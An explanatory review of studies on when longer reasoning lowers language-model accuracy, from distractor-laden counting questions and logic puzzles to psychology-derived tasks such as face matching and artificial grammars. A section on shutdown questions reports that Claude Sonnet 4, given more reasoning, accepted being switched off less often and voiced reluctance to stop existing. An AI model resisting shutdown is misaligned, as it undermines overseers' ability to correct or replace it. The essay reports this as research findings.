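One question starts with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but there are one to five distractors in between. These are either mathematical statements, for example about probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

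With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got almost all of these questions right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the version with mathematical distractors, in both designs, and to about 80% on the version with code when the researchers set a budget. Its accuracy also fell when the prompt made using the full budget optional, so the instruction to use every token can't be the only cause.

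The largest drop in the study is less convincing evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when the researchers ranked its answers by length. When they set a reasoning budget, its accuracy showed no clear trend. The invented model above had a drop of about the same size, even though longer reasoning only helped it. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved with a larger budget, but their accuracy fell with length when their answers were ranked. The researchers also used a compressed version of R1, which may have been weaker than the original.

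The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 hardly declined on the mathematical version. On the version with code, o3 improved with more reasoning but remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4, even after Claude's decline. Someone who switched to o3 to avoid that decline would therefore have got more wrong answers there.

The type of distractor also matters. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by about two points at most. Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary school arithmetic, even when the problems contained easy but irrelevant details. Distractors seem to do harm only when they give the model something to work out, such as a probability. In the reasoning that the researchers read, models tried to use all the information in the prompt, and some considered the simple answer before going back to the distractors. Trying to use all the information would help a student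 in most exams, where the numbers in a question are usually relevant.

### Famous paradoxes with trivial questions

The researchers also wrote 812 questions that look like famous puzzles. One imitates the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. The question describes a room of people, gives the chance of a shared birthday as 50.7%, and asks how many rooms there are. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to catch applicants using chatbots.

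In both designs, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on these questions when they reasoned longer. Their answers typically named the paradox and then applied its well-known solution. This resembles the Einstellung effect, except that the chess Grandmasters did better when they looked further.

Another result suggests that familiarity is part of the cause. Extra distractors lowered accuracy on the fruit questions but raised it on the paradoxes when the researchers set a budget, most of all for o3. They argue that the added text made the paradox harder to recognise. If so, it worked a little like moving the bishop on the chessboard, although extra text changes a question more than moving one piece changes a position.

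### Predicting students' grades

In a more realistic task, the models had to predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as their hours of sleep, hours of study and stress level. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades.

When the prompt contained no examples, four of the nine models became less accurate with a larger reasoning budget, one became more accurate, and four showed no clear trend. The losses may have been small, since the researchers counted any clear rise of more than 0.05 in the typical error as a decline. DeepSeek R1, one of the four that declined, sometimes gave a student's ID number instead of a grade. Its result deserves less weight because a few such mistakes can distort an average error.

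When Claude Opus 4 answered at once, its predictions tracked study time fairly well. As it reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. The model started with a sound expectation and reasoned its way out of it, which is the opposite of relying too much on a prior. Similarly, the students in Wilson and Schooler's study agreed less with experts' ranking of jams when they wrote down their reasons.

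Every model became more accurate when the prompt included eight or 16 other students with their grades. With these examples, o3-mini was the only model that longer reasoning still made less accurate. The models looked for the students most similar to the new one and based their predictions on those. Longer reasoning seems to be riskier when a model has nothing to check its ideas against.

### Logic puzzles on which the two designs disagree

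The last main task used 200 "zebra puzzles", in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which job, who sits where and so on. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens of reasoning if the solver makes no mistakes, so all of them fit within the limits.

On these puzzles, the conclusion depends on the experiment's design. The table shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning. The rest showed no clear trend.

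| Task | Budget: worse | Budget: better | Ranking: worse | Ranking: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Predicting grades without examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that models overthink logic puzzles more when left to choose their own length, but confusion explains the result at least as well. In the longest answers, the models tried one hypothesis after another, particularly when trying to resolve a contradiction. A model can reach a contradiction in a solvable puzzle only if an earlier step was wrong, so in these answers the mistake probably came before much of the extra writing.

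The grades are better evidence of harm, because more declines appeared there with the budgets than with the ranking. Across all three tasks, a larger budget clearly hurt in seven of 27 cases and clearly helped in eight. The tasks were designed to expose the harms of long reasoning, so these results probably make long reasoning look worse than it usually is. All nine models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so the size of the losses may have changed.

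### Easy questions on which reasoning does no harm

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on a set of hard problems and on easy questions without deliberate distractors, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Four of the models in the table below can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so each can be compared with itself.

| Model | Easy, off | Easy, on | Hard, off | Hard, on | Reasoning tokens per easy question |
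|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% | 706 |

All four models did slightly better on easy questions when they reasoned, although the researchers say that reasoning models overthink such questions without doing better on them. The gains look small because the models made few errors to begin with, but reasoning removed between 44% and 73% of each model's errors. Whether that justifies using more than 1,500 tokens on a question about a steel rod depends on what the tokens cost.

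The choice of questions limits what these figures can show. The researchers kept a general question only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the expected answer all eight times it was asked. This removed ambiguous questions and probably most traps. The scores could still have fallen a lot, so the results are good evidence that reasoning rarely makes answers to plain, easy questions worse. The large gains on the hard problems are partly a result of the selection, since the researchers kept a type of hard problem only if a tiny model with reasoning clearly beat a huge one without it.

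The study's main score for easy questions penalizes unnecessary reasoning. A correct answer gets full credit with no reasoning, three quarters of the credit after 250 tokens of reasoning, and none after 1,000. Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of the easy questions correctly but scored only 16.3 out of 100, so a reader who saw only the score could easily mistake the model's long reasoning for inaccuracy.

Models also seem to judge difficulty by superficial features. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens per option. Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink shortened their reasoning on easy questions by 23% without changing their accuracy there. A length-control method that two of the researchers had developed earlier made heavier cuts. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by less than a point on the easy questions but by 13 points on the hard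 ones, a clear case of underthinking.

### Switching reasoning on and off in newer tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three tests of this ability. The first uses stories in which people move an object and leave the room. Its questions range from where the object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. The second test uses conversations, and the third covers a broad mix of mental states. Two of the models ran with reasoning both on and off.

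| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Conversations | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Broad mix | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. The researchers also varied o3's reasoning effort. On the nested beliefs, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, which was still above the 60.7% that GPT-4o scored without reasoning. On the other two tests, the setting made almost no difference.

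A limit on output length could also produce the collapse that Gong and colleagues attribute to slow thinking. Where they could, they capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on the nested beliefs cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. The cap would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Repeating the test with a much higher cap would show how much of the collapse remains. Knowing whether the cap applied to o3 would also help.

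In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models on operations with single letters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome (reads the same in both directions). They gave 800 strings to Qwen3.6-27B and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
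| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Reasoning helped the model when it was given no examples but hurt it when it was given some. With four examples, nearly all the harm was on real palindromes, which the model rejected 23% of the time with reasoning on and 9% with it off. The examples probably showed answers without working, which may have disrupted the model's usual way of reasoning. If so, this is the same problem that solved examples seem to cause for some other strong models. Reasoning made almost no difference to another model, Gemma 4 31B, on the four easier tasks.

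Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that ordinary models answered 58.4% of one set of logic questions correctly, while reasoning models answered 54.1%. The researchers think these questions can be solved by recognising the form of an argument. The ordinary models skipped steps in 34.2% of their answers, compared with 20.3% for the reasoning models, but still scored higher. However, the study compared separately trained models, four of each kind and none with more than nine billion parameters, so the gap may come from their training and not from the reasoning itself. The reasoning models did better on four of the study's six benchmarks.

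### Tasks that larger models once failed

Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly did not get worse at the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks as they reasoned for longer. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on these tasks, so *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* concludes that size and reasoning length expose different weaknesses.

The main exception was a simple instruction to end a famous quotation with a different word. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on this task with reasoning on than off, although reasoning for longer made it no worse. The largest PaLM model had failed the same task almost completely when Wei and colleagues told it to think step by step. A chain of thought puts more text between the instruction and the answer, and that text may include the familiar ending.

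On some tasks, though, longer reasoning made models better at following instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 got better at using a redefined symbol and at breaking a pattern when told to. All three models got better at copying a sentence without correcting its mistake, and o3 and o4-mini also improved on the quotations.

### Statements about being switched off

The same study tested whether longer reasoning changes how models answer questions about their own future. In one of 953 such questions, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model is asked whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers when it reasoned least and 47% when it reasoned most. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71%.

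Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being switched off. With a large reasoning budget, it often said it was reluctant to stop existing, then questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated. The model was choosing between two written answers, so these results don't show that it would resist being switched off.

A drop of 13 points on so many questions is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers singled out this set from 15 sets of safety questions because its trends were clear, and most of the other sets showed little or no change. They recommend testing a model's safety at many reasoning lengths. This seems right even if the effect is confined to one model, because a developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

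### Agents and the evidence in transcripts

An agent is a model that acts, for example by running code or searching files, and uses the result to decide what to do next. It can overthink by planning at length when a single action would answer the question, like a programmer who spends an hour predicting whether a test will pass when running it takes a second. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied this choice between reasoning and acting. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* summarises their results as showing that overthinking made agents perform worse and cost more to run.

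A correlation between long plans and poor results does not show that planning causes the failures, and ranking answers by length has the same weakness. An agent that is stuck has more to write about, so its plans would be longer even if planning did no harm. Giving the same agent the same tasks with different reasoning budgets would show whether longer reasoning itself hurts performance.

Nyandwi and colleagues show that transcripts can mislead. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 written solutions for habits such as expressing doubt or correcting an earlier step. Among solutions to text-only questions, those that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. The researchers then had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, solve each of 250 maths problems eight times. When they compared solutions to the same problem with each other, expressing doubt made no clear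 difference to accuracy. Much of the original gap may have arisen because hard questions produce both doubt and errors.

In the study, correctness was most strongly linked to well-judged confidence. Solutions whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, and the others 20.0%. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each solution. A judge that knows an answer is wrong will tend to label its confidence as misplaced, so the method itself probably produced some of this link. A judge without the correct answers would give a fairer estimate.

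Transcripts are more useful for suggesting causes than for confirming them. For example, among solutions with at least one detected fault, those that corrected an earlier step were 39 percentage points more likely to end with the right answer. The corrections may have led to the right answers, or models may correct themselves mainly on problems they are able to solve. A researcher could test this by suppressing the corrections and seeing whether accuracy falls, as Ding and colleagues did with the word "wait".

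## Tasks in which thinking harms people, given to models

Liu and colleagues drew their tests from psychology, whereas most of the tests described so far began with a suspected weakness of language models. They looked for tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, adapted those tasks for models, and compared the models' direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought. Theirs is the most direct test of whether a human failure predicts a model failure.

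Their rule has two conditions: thinking in words hurts people on the task, and the limitation that causes the harm also applies to the model. All six of their tasks seemed to meet the first, but they argued that only three meet the second.

| Task | Why thinking in words hurts people, according to Liu and colleagues | Does the limit apply to models? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | It pushes them towards simple rules that miss the real pattern | Yes |
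| Matching faces | Words capture single features better than their arrangement | Yes |
| Labels with exceptions | Explaining favours broad rules over individual cases | Yes |
| Logical inconsistency | People untrained in logic explain a contradiction away | No, because models have read a lot of logic |
| Tilted cups | Words replace a more accurate imagined movement | No, because models have no such imagery to lose |
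| Choosing an apartment | There are too many facts to remember | No, because the facts stay in the prompt |

### Strings from a hidden grammar

An artificial grammar works like a small map of one-way roads, each marked with a letter. Any route from start to finish spells a valid string. People who study a set of valid strings can later tell new valid strings from invalid ones better than chance, but can't explain how. In a 1993 experiment, people who were asked to put their thinking into words did worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only some studies find harm when people are told to look for rules.

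The models' version of the task used 100 generated grammars. In each prompt, the model saw 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings were valid, and the other half had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
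| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |

In one case, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC because it had six letters, and wrote that all the examples had seven. In fact, nine of the 15 examples had five or six letters. A better method is to check pairs of neighbouring letters, which gives no reason to reject the string. All five of its pairs appear in the examples: DG, GB and BD in DGBDC, DQ in FDQMUMR, and QC in FDMQUQC.

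Telling GPT-4o to use letter pairs helped only a little. On a sample of 440 problems, it scored 68.4% with this advice, 62.5% with an ordinary chain of thought and 94.0% when it answered directly. Chain of thought also lowered scores on two simpler kinds of grammar, though scores on the simplest kind were perfect with or without it.

The paper's most quoted figure, a loss of 36.3 points, comes from the same 440 problems. It is the gap between o1-preview, which scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o answering directly. This has the form of a crossover, since the model built to reason scored lower than an ordinary one, but the two models also differ in training. GPT-4o's own loss of 31.5 points on these problems is better evidence because only the prompt changed.

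Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit the rule. Liu and colleagues point out that both of its scores were below Claude 3 Opus's direct score, but comparing two models doesn't show whether reasoning hurt Sonnet. The rule also doesn't explain why GPT-4o lost so much more than the others.

### Faces and the words for them

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face. In this group, 38% then picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of those who had done something else. This was the first report of verbal overshadowing.

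The finding has held up, but the size of the effect depends on timing. *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin et al., 2014) reports two versions of the experiment. In the first, run by 31 laboratories, a mistake in the protocol had people write the description straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. Describing the robber lowered correct choices by only 4 percentage points. When 22 of the laboratories restored the original order, the loss was 16 points, and all 22 found a loss.

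The cause is less certain. People who had described the robber and then failed to pick him were less likely to accuse someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there. Describing a face may therefore make people more cautious as well as damage their memory of it. Since the robber was always among the photographs, caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest also using line-ups without the robber to tell these explanations apart.

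Liu and colleagues turned this into a matching task. A model saw one computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five others, who all shared the same age group, hair colour and other listed features. Chain of thought lowered the scores of all six models, though one drop could have been chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

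The result agrees with the prediction, but the task differs from the human one in two important ways. The first face stayed in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it. The model also couldn't answer that the person wasn't there. So if describing a robber mainly makes people cautious about picking anyone, the models' losses must have another cause.

Liu and colleagues argue that thinking harms face recognition because words describe faces poorly. They present one variation of their test as support, but it is evidence against this explanation. The five faces in it differed in the listed features, so a model could note that the person has red hair and rule out everyone else. If the explanation were right, thinking should have done less harm here. Instead, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, a drop more than twice as large as on the original version. The variation used only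 100 sets of faces, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

The pictures may also have contained a clue unrelated to the face. The researchers generated the two matching pictures side by side in a single image and made the wrong answers separately. A model answering directly could have matched lighting or texture, which a model writing about ears and hairstyles would have ignored. Using photographs of real people taken on different days would remove this clue.

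### A neat rule that crowds out the answers

In the third task, the solver sorts ten vehicles into class A or class B. It sees one vehicle at a time, guesses, and learns whether the guess was right. It goes through the ten repeatedly, in a new order each time, until it gets every vehicle right in one pass or has made 15 passes. The list below is adapted from an example in Liu and colleagues. It leaves out transmission type, seat covers and number of doors, which are unrelated to the class.

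| Licence plate | Description | Class | Class predicted by climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | **B** |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | **A** |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B | B |
| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B | B |
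| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

A solver soon notices that vehicles for cold places belong to class A and vehicles for warm places to class B. This rule is right for only eight of the ten vehicles, even on the fifteenth pass. After one pass, however, the solver has seen every licence plate with its class, so from the second pass on it can classify every vehicle correctly by looking up its plate. For example, it can look up D56KLM and answer A, although the rule would put this jungle vehicle in class B.

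In a 2013 study by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people who had to explain the vehicles' classes learned them more slowly and made more errors, because they kept looking for a general rule. The models had an advantage over those people because all the earlier vehicles, guesses and corrections stayed in the prompt. Even so, using a chain of thought instead of answering directly raised the average number of passes they needed through the vehicles from 2.9 to 12.5 for GPT-4o, from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

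GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought levelled off at about eight out of ten, which is what the climate rule would give. The chain of thought had helped on the first pass, when no plate was familiar yet. A general rule suits new vehicles, and most problems that people bring to a model are new. Relying on the rule is a disadvantage in this task because the same ten vehicles keep coming back and their plates become familiar.

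Better instructions removed the harm. When the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on the plate and check whether it had appeared before, the model made no errors on the second pass in any of the 15 trials, with or without a chain of thought. The model could use the right method while reasoning, but didn't use it without being told to.

Another variation suggests that a preference for simple rules isn't the whole cause. The researchers replaced the plate with a "plate type" of 0 for every class A vehicle and 1 for every class B vehicle, a simpler rule than the one about climate and one without exceptions. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o still failed to sort the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. When it answered directly, it needed fewer than two passes on average.

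The model may be more likely to choose rules that fit its prior knowledge. A vehicle's use on glaciers seems more relevant to its class than a 0 does. In one transcript, GPT-4o introduced the idea that "Class A" usually means heavy commercial vehicles, which nothing in the task supports. If this explanation is right, the model failed partly because it relied too much on prior knowledge, and the chain of thought gave that knowledge more chances to affect the answer.

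### Three tasks where no harm was expected

The logic task pairs a rule with a second statement. Suppose the rule is that if it rains, the street always gets wet. "It is raining, but the street is not getting wet" contradicts the rule, while "the street is not getting wet" doesn't, because it may not be raining. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people became worse at spotting contradictions after explaining how both statements could be true. They had chosen participants with no training in logic.

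On the largest of three sets of statements, GPT-4o scored 53.2% when answering directly, barely better than guessing, and 93.9% with a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about two points. But Claude 3 Opus got worse on all three sets, by three to eight points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about five points on two of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these two losses may mirror the human effect. They describe the two models as the best at answering directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher direct scores than Claude 3 Opus on all three sets and still improved. The losses are also hard to reconcile with the rule. All these models were trained on a great deal of text about logic, so knowledge of logic can't explain why some improved and others got worse.

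The cup task shows a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape. The solver has to choose how far to fill the empty glass so that both start to pour at the same angle. Schwartz and Black found in 1999 that people were more accurate when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned in words. A formula also gives the answer. For straight-sided glasses that are at least half full, water reaches the rim at an angle θ for which

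tan θ = 2 × (height of glass − height of water) ÷ width

The empty space above the water must therefore grow in proportion to the width. If a glass 4 units tall and 2 wide holds water 3 units deep, a glass of the same height but 3 wide needs water 2.5 units deep (4 − 1 × 3/2).

Five models chose among four marked levels, and a chain of thought didn't significantly change any of their scores. Most scores were between 35% and 42% with or without one, compared with 25% for guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had no intuition about tilting for verbal reasoning to disrupt. But since the formula exists, a chain of thought could have helped a lot, and it didn't. The models may have had trouble reading the heights in the drawing, which would keep scores low however they reasoned. One model lost eight points, but with only 100 problems, that could be chance or a real loss as large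 as some of those on the face task.

### The apartment study and its replications

The apartment task comes from Dijksterhuis's research on choosing after a distraction. In the 2004 study, people read 48 statements about four apartments, and those who then did an unrelated task chose better than those who deliberated.

Researchers doubted the finding long before the experiments on models. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, combined 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helps. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the benefit and reported further failures to find it.

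The strongest test is the Dutch experiment mentioned earlier, with almost 400 people, reported in *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2015). The researchers followed a list, published by supporters of the effect, of conditions under which it should be strong. Even so, students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after a word-search puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, so people given the usual three minutes spend most of it waiting.

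The same paper combines 61 published results, which favour distraction by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. However, the significant benefits all come from small, less precise studies. This pattern would arise if small studies that found no benefit often went unpublished. After a standard correction for such missing studies, the average benefit falls to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

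Liu and colleagues cite only the original finding. Their version of the task gave models 80 statements about each of four apartments and a score for how much the tenant would like or dislike each quality, so a model could find the best apartment by adding up the scores. Chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points at each of three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o improved only on the easiest level. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest level, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

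The researchers attribute the gains to the models' access to every fact, and accept that the set-up favours models over people. But if deliberating doesn't reliably hurt people here either, the task doesn't meet the first condition of the rule, so a model's improvement on it is no evidence that the second condition matters.

### How well the rule predicts

Liu and colleagues tested their choice of tasks against 378 earlier comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from these and compared them with their own 50 results. No sample had a worse average effect, and only 11 had as many losses. Tasks in which thinking harms people therefore seem a better place to look for losses than tasks in general.

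On average, however, chain of thought lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, because large gains on logic offset the losses elsewhere. This average covers 47 of the 50 comparisons, as the paper's tables don't report changes in accuracy for the three involving vehicles. Without Llama's three apartment results, where missing answers caused much of the drop, the average becomes a gain of nearly two points.

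The second condition improves the prediction considerably.

| Tasks | Comparisons | Comparisons with a loss | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars and faces (harm expected) | 15 | 14 | −8.9 |
| Logic, cups and apartments (no harm expected) | 32 | 13 | +3.8 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six tasks and results from several models on the same task are not independent. Someone who picked three of the six tasks at random as the harmful ones would be right one time in 20. That is modest evidence even if the researchers fixed all their predictions beforehand. Their paper states the expectations before the results, but it explains the last three tasks in light of how the models did, and it doesn't mention registering the predictions in advance.

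After seeing a result, researchers can too easily decide that models do or don't share the human limit that would explain it. If describing faces had done models no harm, the obvious explanation would have been that they can still see the first face while people have to remember it. If reasoning had hurt every model on the logic task, the researchers could have argued that models learn from human text and so pick up the human habit of explaining contradictions away. Both arguments are reasonable, so a firmer test would change the limit itself, for example by hiding the apartment statements after the model has read them. Liu and colleagues mention using an agent with a limited memory, and concede that changes they made in adapting the tasks may explain why some of the human effects disappeared.

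In the abstract of the version that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on the other three tasks as "mixed, with positive, neutral, and negative changes". In the paper, they call their approach a heuristic that won't predict performance perfectly.

The six tasks also test deliberation more than expertise. The people in the face replication were students, those in the logic study had no training in logic, and an invented grammar is new to everyone. Recognising faces is the main exception, since nearly every adult has practised it for years. The results therefore bear on whether too much thinking harms both people and models, but they can't show whether more skilled people or more capable models are at greater risk. None of the tasks is comparable to a footballer's trouble with a practised movement.

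### Newer models and false descriptions

Nobody seems to have repeated all six tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. It would be easy, because Liu and colleagues released their questions and many newer models can answer with reasoning on or off. A repeat could therefore test the same model both ways instead of comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o.

Larni and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on and off on a letter-string task involving palindromes. When the prompt included solved examples, the model did worse with reasoning on. All of its answers were readable, so a scoring fault doesn't explain the drop. But the rule for palindromes is easy to state, so the task doesn't test whether verbal reasoning interferes with using a pattern the model can't describe.

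*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result. Tests of implicit bias measure associations that may be learned statistically, as an artificial grammar is. If reasoning weakens a model's use of such patterns, it should lower accuracy on grammars but might also reduce bias. The paper reports a selective reduction in bias.

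In the closest recent test of verbal overshadowing, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) asked models that can read images about spatial relations, such as which of two shapes is in front. Chain of thought lowered the accuracy of six of eight openly available models by 1.4 to 9.2 points. When one set of pictures was excluded because the shape in front was always drawn larger, three models lost accuracy and one gained. Neutral filler of the same length as the reasoning made little difference when it came in a separate turn, so the harm came from the content of the reasoning.

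To find out how, Zhang used pairs of pictures that differed only in which shape was in front. After a model wrote its reasoning about one picture, Zhang removed the concluding sentence and gave the model the remaining text with the other picture. On a scale from 0 (the answer ignores the picture) to 100 (the answer always follows it), one model scored 76.5 when answering directly and 8.9 with its earlier text in the prompt. Once the model had written that the hexagon was in front, it mostly answered from that sentence, even though the picture was still there.

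In 57% of the 3,014 cases where a chain of thought turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had written a false relation. In another 24%, it had written a true relation but drawn the wrong conclusion. Whether the chain of thought helped or hurt depended largely on whether the written relation was more accurate than the direct answer.

Similarly, describing a wine in Melcher and Schooler's experiment hurt intermediate drinkers but not experts, who had the vocabulary to match their palates. Six leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were also unharmed in Zhang's tests, because they wrote relations as accurately as they answered directly. Size alone didn't protect models, since an open model with 32 billion parameters showed the same weakness as smaller ones.

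Zhang's result also suggests a cause other than the one in Liu and colleagues' rule. "In front of" is easy to put into words, so a poor fit between language and pictures can't explain why the models wrote it about the wrong shape. The same may be true of GPT-4o's larger loss on faces that were easy to describe. Checking its descriptions against the pictures would show how often it missed the right face because its description was false.

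## Which causes people and models share, and which they do not

The chess masters and the models that failed the altered riddles both gave a familiar answer when a better one was available. But the same mistake can have different causes, and the cause determines which other mistakes to expect and what might prevent them. Researchers can trace some model errors to how often words appear in the training text. Explanations of the human errors rest mostly on theories of memory, and several of these theories fit the same results.

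### Why a frequent solution comes first

Bilalić and colleagues set out three theories of how practice makes a solution come to mind quickly. John Anderson's theory, ACT-R, treats a skill as a set of rules that link situations to actions. Practice merges small rules into larger ones and strengthens those that work, and a familiar position triggers the strongest rule. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, people store a memory of each case they meet. These memories race against one another and against slower step-by-step reasoning, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Template theory, which Gobet helped to develop, describes expert memory as an index of patterns, or chunks. The largest patterns, called templates, have slots for details that vary. If a player has met a solution in many kinds of position, many entries in the index lead to it, so the player reaches it sooner.

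Each theory also has to explain why the Grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first but found the shorter mate seconds later. Logan's race shows how this could happen. Suppose a Candidate Master has stored 90 examples of the smothered mate and 10 of the shorter, rarer one, while a Grandmaster has stored 900 and 100. If every memory is equally likely to come to mind first, both players will think of the smothered mate first 90% of the time. But the Grandmaster has ten times as many memories of the rarer mate, so in a simple version of the race, one of them comes to mind about ten times as fast. A stronger rule or a better-indexed pattern would have the same effect, so we can't use the chess results to choose between the theories.

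A language model also favours what appeared often in its training data, because learning to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression) raises the probability of common continuations. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from this that models would be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

A shift cipher is one such task. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

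*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On other tasks, high scores hid the effect of frequency. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common, and from the second letters, which is rare, but the rare version took far more reasoning tokens. It also sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but did better in alphabetical order when every word began with "i", which made sorting harder. Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tasks, so researchers may need harder versions or token counts to detect the effect.

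### Counting phrases in the training text

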